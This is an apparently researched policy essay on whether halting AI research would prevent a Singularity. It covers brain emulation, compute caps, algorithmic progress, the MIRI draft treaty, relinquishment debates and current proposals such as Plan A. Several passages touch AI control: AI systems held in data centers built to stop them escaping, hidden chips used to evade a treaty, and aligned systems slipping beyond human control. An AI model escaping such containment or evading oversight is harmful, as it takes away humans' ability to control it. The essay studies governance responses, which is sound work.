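Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it gets the right results by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. They contrast an emulation, which would have the person's childhood memories, with a language model trained on the person's diary. The language model might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary.

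A copied brain wouldn't have to match the original that closely to bring about a Singularity. A copy that had lost its childhood memories but could still do good research would be enough, especially if its owners could run thousands of them or speed them up. Some people would welcome brain copying as a safer route than AI. But there is no evidence yet that a rough copy of a brain can think at all.

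The best test so far is a model of the whole adult fruit fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 and based on a female fly's wiring diagram. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total, which decays over time, reaches a threshold. The researchers stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were right, which is impressive for such simple neurons. But these are two well-studied circuits, and the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those in a living brain. The model also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave.

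In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems went further and said it had put an emulated fly brain into a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the published code is based on Shiu's model. Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* reports experts' objection that Eon had run a static map through a physics engine and had not uploaded a fly's mind. Within two years, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons, about 560 times as many as in the fly model, but the largest mapping projects under way aim to cover 2% or 3% of a mouse brain.

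Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. One model from the Chinese-led Digital Twin Brain project has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and runs on 14,012 graphics chips. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses. But nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so the Digital Twin Brain's builders estimated the model's connections from brain scans that show nothing smaller than a cube three millimeters wide. Their model also runs at least 65 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one year would take at least 65 years, compared with Cannell's thirty seconds.

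The main obstacle is therefore a lack of data, not computing power, and a complete map would supply only part of what modelers need. A map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how a neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers learn this by recording living neurons, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, they have recorded about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about a millimeter. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a full recording of a human brain at this level of detail will never be possible.

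Researchers hope to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals, then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. This might work, and emulation would then depend mostly on mapping. Mapping has no physical limit comparable to the one on recording from living brains, because dead tissue can be scanned slowly. But nobody knows yet which biological details a model has to include.

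### Byrnes's shortcut

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks engineers could skip most of this. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he discusses a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls a rhythm in the digestive system of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

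Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the cortex. He sees it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen next, and uses those predictions to choose actions that bring rewards. If a group of neurons helps with that job, there should be an understandable reason, and a programmer should be able to write code that helps in the same way. He does not extend this to the hypothalamus and brainstem, older parts of the brain that contain many instincts. Evolution may have shaped an instinct to suit hundreds of unrelated situations, without any simple logic. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm.

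Cannell defended a similar view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. His best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which scientists rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed the features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Similarly, some blind people who find their way by echoes process the sounds largely in "visual" cortex. Cannell also argued that the genome is too small to specify a large brain's wiring in detail, so most of what the brain can do must come from learning. The rival view, popular in evolutionary psychology, is that the mind is a collection of specialized modules, each evolved to solve a particular problem.

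The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone was more cautious in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016). He thought it most plausible that all areas of the cortex exchange signals in a common format, less plausible that they learn by a common rule, and least plausible that they carry out the same computation. He compared the areas to a hand and a foot, which grow from related genetic programs but differ in ways that matter. He also noted that intelligence depends on structures outside the cortex, such as the hippocampus and basal ganglia. He guessed that the brain might use twenty or thirty basic processes in all.

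This makes the job larger but doesn't refute Byrnes. The ferret experiment supports a common learning rule, which is most of what he needs, and Marblestone himself thought that twenty or thirty processes would be few enough for scientists to understand and use in AI. But the evidence that anyone is close to finishing the job is poor. Byrnes says that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are toys. He calls his optimism a gut feeling and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries.

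Critics also argue that the right algorithm would not be enough, because a human brain is of little use without years of upbringing. Nobody knows of a brilliant person who grew up without human contact. Byrnes replies that a programmer could provide a good enough upbringing fairly easily, for instance by giving the program access to the internet. Both sides accept that someone would have to train the program.

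Byrnes thinks the order of discoveries matters a great deal. In his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem steer the cortex by sending it rewards, and human kindness and other social instincts begin there. If scientists work out the cortex first, they will know how to build a powerful learner but not how to make it care about people, and its motives could be completely alien. He therefore wants scientists to study the social instincts first, and does so himself. A ban on cortical research would roughly produce the order he prefers, since the hypothalamus and brainstem are not part of the cortex. But it would be hard to write such a ban for projects that map whole brains, because they collect information about the cortex and these other structures at the same time.

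### Chips that imitate neurons

For a long time the main argument for neuromorphic chips was energy efficiency. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single graphics chip uses hundreds. Olin-Ammentorp, who works on neuromorphic chips, compares brains and graphics chips by the energy they use per word. A person who speaks 200 words a minute on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word, and language models on ordinary graphics chips now use less than that. This is possible because they serve many users at once, which divides the energy needed to move the model's data through memory among those users.

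Brains do have an advantage in memory. The largest of the 170 AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey holds 288 gigabytes, and he estimates that a brain stores at least 200 times as much, in the same place it computes. Brains also learn continually, while companies train a model first and then put it to use. He argues that chip designers should borrow these features, and he expects the benefits mainly outside data centers, in machines that operate in the physical world.

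Byrnes doubts that neuromorphic hardware will matter for AGI and says most researchers in the field are working on low-power sensors. When a reader objected that human-level AI would need the brain's efficiency, he answered that a computer could be about 10,000 times less efficient and still cost no more to run than a worker on his local minimum wage. That is about right, since the brain uses roughly 20 watts, and 10,000 times that is 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

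Researchers do use the chips to run brain models. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) put the fly's wiring diagram on an Intel chip. A better chip does not supply the mind that would run on it. But if emulation ever becomes possible, hardware like this might make it cheap and fast, and something like Cannell's machine would be worth worrying about again.

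### How much AI owes to neuroscience

Even if brain research can't produce a superhuman mind by itself, it might help AI researchers do so. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of biological ones, and Cannell thinks the ferret experiment helped persuade AI researchers that a single learning algorithm could learn many different tasks.

Nobody seems to have measured how much neuroscience has contributed to recent AI. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) measured AI's influence on neuroscience by tracking where citations to neuroscience papers come from. It found that papers involving AI spread less widely within neuroscience than other papers did, at least from the 1990s onward. This is weak evidence about neuroscience's influence on AI, and citations would be a poor measure of that anyway, because a company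 that uses an idea may never publish it.

The remaining evidence is expert opinion. Olin-Ammentorp, who would like biology to matter more, concedes that engineers made many of the modern advances without a clear parallel in the brain. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* is much more hopeful. Its author, who used to manage the program that produced the mouse map, predicts that a new institute could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years and then use the findings to build language models that reason better. The author is also asking for at least $1 billion to start the institute, and gives no example of a language model that a circuit map has already improved.

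AI research now helps neuroscience more than the reverse. AI traces the neurons in brain maps, while the most capable AI systems came from large training runs rather than knowledge of the cortex. That could change if someone found the cortex's learning rule, which might help AI learn from less data, since people learn from far less text than language models do.

### If only AI research stopped

If AI laboratories closed, neuroscientists might still discover how the cortex learns. To turn that discovery into a mind, someone would have to write a program and train it, probably on a great many chips. That is AI research by any reasonable definition, so the halt would already forbid it. The discovery would still be dangerous because, once published, it would be available to anyone who broke the halt, and to everyone after the halt ended. There is therefore a case for restricting this kind of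 brain research because it helps AI research.

Brain emulation is the only kind of brain research that might produce a superhuman mind on its own. A team could build a working brain model without inventing any new AI, and could sincerely describe the project as medicine. Whether a halt on AI would cover the project depends on how the halt defined AI. Emulation isn't yet feasible because mapping a brain costs too much, recordings of brain activity are lacking, and researchers don't know which details matter. A halt on AI would slow the mapping further. Byrnes expects human-level AI to arrive before anyone can upload a mind, and nothing in the fly or mouse results suggests otherwise.

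At present, cortical research might help AI research but could not produce a superhuman mind on its own. The two are therefore not equals, contrary to premise 2. The longer a halt on AI lasted, the less safe it would be to assume this still held. A few years would make little difference, but several decades might be enough to develop brain emulation, especially if more people worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. That number could multiply if even a small share of the AI researchers put out of work by a halt moved into the field.

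## Which AI research would have to stop

Brain research can't yet produce a superhuman mind on its own, so a halt would have to work mainly by stopping AI research. AI research, which Premise 2 treats as one activity, includes work on spam filters, self-driving cars and models that predict the shapes of proteins, as well as the training methods behind the most capable models. A law that stopped only research would let companies keep building larger models with the methods they already have. Anthropic, for example, divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, and engineering includes writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training.

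### What makes AI models better

Developers improve AI models by using more compute, better algorithms, and more or better data. Chip designers help by making compute cheaper.

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Those two rates multiply to roughly five, so most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

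Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The safety report estimates a two- to sixfold reduction a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, but its results for different families of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

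The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A commenter objected that this result depends mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

New algorithms may not explain most of these gains. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement comes from better data. Developers once trained models on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written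 by other models. If Millidge is right, a ban on new algorithms would miss much of the progress unless it also covered data.

Larger training runs may explain some of the rest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3×10^16 FLOP. Companies may therefore have gained a lot of efficiency just by using a few good ideas in larger runs.

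Researchers disagree about how much compute and algorithms each contribute to AI progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold among those models. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the same period. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, algorithmic progress probably contributes more than compute, perhaps 60% or 80% of the total.

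Part of the disagreement is about which years and which kinds of training to count. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. This leaves out most of post-training, the later training in which developers might reward a model for correct answers. Post-training has become much more important since the first year in their data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. A halt that limited only compute would not have prevented that improvement.

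### How a cap on compute weakens

Even so, limiting compute is one of the simplest partial halts. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) proposed indefinite hard limits on how much computation is used to train any one neural network and on how fast the network runs.

Better methods weaken such a limit. If they improve threefold a year, a fixed capability needs 3^*n* times less compute after *n* years. Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. Suppose that governments cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less. The compute needed to match Grok 4 then falls as follows:

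| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 |
| 2 | 5.6×10^25 |
| 4 | 6.2×10^24 |
| 6 | 6.9×10^23 |
| 10 | 8.5×10^21 |

If methods improve threefold a year, training a model as good as Grok 4 becomes legal during the sixth year. At twofold a year this would take nine years, and at Ho's rate of tenfold it would take less than three. After ten years at the threefold rate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could train such a model in about a week. If chips also keep improving at the current rate, the cost of a fixed capability would fall about 4.5-fold a year.

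Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the threefold rate to make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. They share one of the fears behind the *If Anyone Builds It* ban, that people could eventually train dangerous AI on home computers, and they consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable even if it were possible.

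The threefold rate might not last under a cap. If much of past progress came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale, fixing the scale would slow further progress. Some of the measured gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but Ho notes that it does not by itself advance the frontier. A cap would therefore probably weaken faster against copies of today's best models than against superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so nobody can calculate how long a given cap would prevent it.

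A cap on single training runs also leaves researchers free to look for better methods. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to a study by Peter Barnett, developers came up with around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Researchers still need larger experiments, but these are usually smaller than the final training run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

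Better algorithms weaken Aguirre's limit on running speed, just as they weaken his limit on training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they cut the cost of running AI models by about two-thirds each year.

An alternative is to limit capability directly. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Better methods lower perplexity even if compute stays the same, so this limit would not weaken as methods improve. But perplexity mostly misses gains from post-training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability,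 but they say no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues therefore combine limits on compute with limits on research. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. It also restricts research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. They list four kinds:

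- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if these would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways of training AI on scattered computers outside monitored buildings, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Researchers could continue controlled activities under monitoring. The office could also redraw the boundaries as AI changed. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, so it covers the kind of progress that Millidge considers most important.

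Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. The first is the steady threefold improvement. The second is that progress sometimes comes in jumps; they cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. The third is that such jumps may become more common if AI models take over more of the research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

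Their remaining reason is that someone might find a different route to AI that needs far less compute than today's neural networks. The draft would allow restrictions on these routes if they begin to look promising, and its examples include connectomics and brain-inspired AI. It would treat some brain research as potential AI research, but wouldn't stop it from the start.

The ban must cover a somewhat broad range of AI research because any large gain in training efficiency weakens the compute limit, whatever the researcher wanted it for. They hope the ban can be narrow outside AI, and expect it to do little damage there, because the draft allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks. They also think few people have the skills to advance general-purpose AI, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

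The chip clauses are broader than this suggests. Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the main chip companies, though they think only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spell-checkers. Scher's later paper leaves open exactly which research to restrict.

### Six hard cases

A ban on research aimed at superintelligence could depend on what researchers intend or on what their work makes possible. A company could easily evade a test of intentions by no longer mentioning superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mostly judge research by its effects, and they would presume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In the table, the last column follows their draft, and the compute cap is a limit of 10^24 FLOP on any new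 training run.

| Research | Total halt | Compute cap | Ban on research aimed at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization theory | Depends on the definition of AI research | No | Only if it improves the training of general-purpose AI |
| Protein models | Yes | Only the largest | No, unless the method is useful for general-purpose AI |
| Making models safe | Yes | Only if it needs a very large run | Only if it also makes models much more capable |
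| Interpretability | Yes | No | Usually not |
| AI chip design | Yes | No | Yes |
| Improving a public model | Yes | Only if the cap includes further training | Yes, if the model becomes more capable in general |

*Optimization theory.* Training a neural network means adjusting billions of numbers to reduce its errors, which is an optimization problem. Airlines use related mathematics to schedule flights. A theorem about optimization in general would probably be legal under the draft, while a new optimizer for language models would fall under its definition of training methods. The wording leaves doubt about small improvements. Muon, the optimizer that cut training time by 21% in a public contest, appears on Millidge's list only as a possible minor gain. But five such savings in a row would make training more than three times as fast, so regulators would have to forbid small improvements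 too or accept their combined effect.

Allowing a model that predicts the shapes of proteins seems safe because it can't write software or plan, but the method behind it may be more general. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper about translation, an application that a treaty like this one might well have allowed. The draft would require countries to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, but these would help only if the discoverers recognized what they had found before they published it.

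*Making models safe.* Some methods that began as safety research also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward answers like those they preferred. OpenAI and others developed the method partly for safety, and it became a standard part of building chatbots. Anthropic gave its research agents a similar problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A solution would help people control strong models and help companies train them.

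A total halt would stop all of this work, which is a problem if the halt is meant to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs only after safety researchers have a record of solving such problems over several years, and nobody could build that record under a total halt.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network, for instance by finding the internal signals that accompany a false answer. They can do much of this without training a new model, so a compute cap would barely affect them. Their findings might eventually suggest better designs, so interpretability is a natural candidate for controlled research. A halt might also need these researchers' help. OpenAI wants the first conditions for exceeding its proposed limits to concern how well people can monitor a model.

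*AI chip design.* A better chip does the same number of operations with less money and electricity, so designing one does not break a limit on operations. Scher and colleagues would forbid it anyway, partly because an illegal data center that used less power would be easier to hide. A ban based only on intent would miss most chip designers, who mainly want to sell chips. It is also unclear which chips count as AI chips. Graphics chips were originally made for video games, and Scher and colleagues would consider restricting research on consumer hardware if it became good at training AI.

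By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A cap on new models alone would allow unlimited further training of the released ones, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to reach that limit.

Much smaller amounts of post-training can make a big difference. Ho cites estimates that a single post-training innovation often improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. People can also get better results without changing the model, by writing better instructions or giving it tools. The draft's definition of training methods leaves out such instructions, although according to its notes, the ban should cover advances in how models run as well as how developers train them.

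### What would remain after research stopped

After a halt, engineers could still use the research already published, including papers on the Transformer and many later methods. Companies keep some of their newest methods secret, but Scher thinks public knowledge may be only several months behind theirs.

Models that have already been released would also remain available. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. On tests of hacking ability, the best public models are six to seven months behind the best private ones, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A halt that began today would therefore leave the public with models close to the current frontier.

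Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to users outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's median estimates for five top developers at the end of 2025 total the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Factories could also keep making chips of existing designs unless a separate rule stopped them. The largest known data center has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Running at half its maximum speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about eight days, or do a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than half an hour. Existing chips and methods would make up much of an overhang, a stock of unused resources that allows a sudden jump if someone breaks the halt.

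Existing models could also help with forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment is out of date now that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues expect that once AI models can do most of the research themselves, someone breaking the rules would need only compute, not human experts. Inspectors would then have to check what people ask existing models to do.

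## Whether anything less than a total halt would be enough

Even a halt that covered training methods, chip designs and the use of existing models would be partial if it left spam filters, protein models and brain research alone. Under premise 3, no partial halt would be enough to prevent a Singularity. Many of the partial halts that people now propose are meant only to delay one until people are ready for it, which is easier than preventing it.

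### The debate over relinquishment

The word "relinquishment" caught on after Joy (2000) used it in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*. He was writing about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he thought small groups would be able to misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone. Unlike bombs, the products might also copy themselves, so one robot could become many. He thought computers might be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, and that a robot species might then replace people.

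He considered two ways of living with the danger. People could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind. They could also build defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the whole planet, but he thought developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. That left relinquishment, which for him included "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

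His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy, so a country that developed them was creating a threat to itself. The reasoning fits AI models quite well, since training one is expensive but copying its weights is easy. But he also saw that a ban is harder to verify when the forbidden work looks like legitimate work, and companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary commercial reasons. He expected a ban to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and scientists brave enough to report violations.

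Joy did not say exactly which knowledge people should give up, and his critics mostly attacked the idea of giving up whole fields. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and had helped to cause them. But he thought abandoning a field such as nanotechnology was untenable, because many separate projects arrive at it simply by making things smaller. He argued that a broad ban would also deprive cancer patients of new treatments and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it. He instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field continues. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, or could make every self-copying machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server.

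Both rules forbid a feature that engineers can recognize in a design and can do without. AI has no obvious equivalent. The closest may be a rule against letting AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, but that concerns how a company works, so inspectors could not check it by examining the finished model. Kurzweil himself was less confident about AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report his view that regulation and partial relinquishment may be insufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the best chance for now is to foster good values in society.

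The philosopher Max More replied to Joy in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of success, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else. He therefore wanted open societies to develop it faster and work on defenses. He also considered relinquishment unethical, because it would deny billions of people cures for disease and aging.

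His point about disarmament works well for technologies that help defenders, such as vaccines. It is weaker for superintelligence if the main danger is that its makers lose control of it, because a careful country that built it first would then have created the danger itself.

James Hughes, whose views Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize, preferred regulation. He wanted government agencies to oversee AGI as they oversee earlier technologies, and countries to cooperate. He argued that outlawing a technology only moves it abroad. He also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent, because no country gave up peaceful research such as vaccine development along with the weapons. With AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous research. That is a problem for Joy, but it also supports premise 3, because regulators who can't tell safe research from dangerous research have to stop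 both or neither.

Sotala and Yampolskiy found that most writers reject broad relinquishment. They reject it too, because they know of no general, multi-purpose technology that people have permanently given up. Berglas, whom they cite, had proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but later told them he no longer thought this could work. These are all judgments about feasibility. A writer can consider a worldwide ban hopeless and still believe that nothing less would prevent a Singularity, so their survey is not much evidence against premise 3.

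### Pauses, moratoriums and conditional bans

People often use "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. The differences matter here, because some kinds of halt are temporary by design:

- *Pause.* Work stops for a limited time and then resumes, even if nothing else has changed.
- *Moratorium.* Authorities suspend an activity while they decide what to do about it, and they can renew the suspension.
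- *Conditional ban.* An activity stays illegal until someone meets stated conditions. If nobody ever does, the ban is permanent.
- *Change in the order of discoveries.* Governments and funders slow dangerous work and speed up protective work, without necessarily stopping either.

A condition can also start a ban instead of ending it. Wilson, also cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, proposed a treaty under which research would continue until a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". States would then have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. Compared with a ban that lifts when a condition is met, this shifts the burden of proof from people who want to build to people who want to stop.

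The idea of changing the order comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it differential technological development or progress. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For AI, this means solving safety problems before building the most capable systems. Byrnes applies similar reasoning to the brain, urging scientists to understand social instincts before the cortex.

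It is often unclear which work to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that better communication networks might give a dangerous AI more machines to reach, or might make the networks more resilient to attack. Writers disagree even about whether to speed up AI research. Some want to develop AGI early, while the hardware is primitive enough to keep progress gradual, because a later start might allow a sudden jump. Changing the order of discoveries would not prevent a Singularity, since the dangerous ones would still arrive, but it could make a Singularity less dangerous.

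### What people now propose

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in 2025, is one of the most restrictive current proposals. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories range from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts their number at more than 50,000.

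The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Under the proposed prohibition, companies could still build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy or education. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call, says the proposal is not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the proposal is still a conditional ban, and it would be permanent if nobody could ever show that superintelligence would be safe.

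If everyone obeyed this prohibition, it would prevent a Singularity through AI almost by definition. But the statement does not specify which work counts as developing superintelligence. A company that trains a somewhat better general-purpose model every few months may not know which one will be superintelligent, since nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Regulators would have to stop development well before that point, and so restrict much of the research that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers.

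The US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar want to go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The bill has the same problem of identifying the dangerous work in advance.

#### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

Other proposals assume that superintelligence will come eventually. In July 2026 a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts superintelligence at 2030 if the two governments do not act. According to Axios' *First look*, the researchers, who include former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, believe that people can slow superintelligence down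 but can't avoid it.

In the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments gradually raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Millions or even billions of these systems then spend several years in data centers designed to keep them from escaping, working out how to make more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI systems share human goals, people give the systems final control over nuclear weapons and similar powers. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterward.

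Semafor describes Plan A as a temporary pause of frontier AI research, but that description fits only the plan's middle years. Even then, AI could do most white-collar jobs, and in some years the economy would more than double. Research would continue in the open. *Total research transparency would be nice* says the plan works mainly through an agreement to let everyone see all AI research and then discuss whether to ban any of it. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should share everything except the models' weights. This would make it harder for a company or country to race ahead in secret, but anyone with hidden chips could use the published methods.

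The contributor gives several reasons not to delay for much longer. The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. The planners also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until a university could afford the hardware to train dangerous AI. Mild measures could slow this improvement, but stopping it entirely might require steps that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. The planners therefore want to stop relying on the agreement within a decade or two. If they are right, a halt that allows research to continue can last only a limited time, even if both governments enforce it well.

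#### Limits relative to human ability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and to put safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They think even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match what people want, could slip beyond human control. Altman has said that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable themselves (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

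Such a limit could prevent a Singularity while AI research continued, because a Singularity requires minds much more capable than humans. But the limit would have to stay close to the human level, and no one has proposed a number. Pachocki suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Altman and Brockman's idea is also for an industry standard, which would not bind a company that refused to join.

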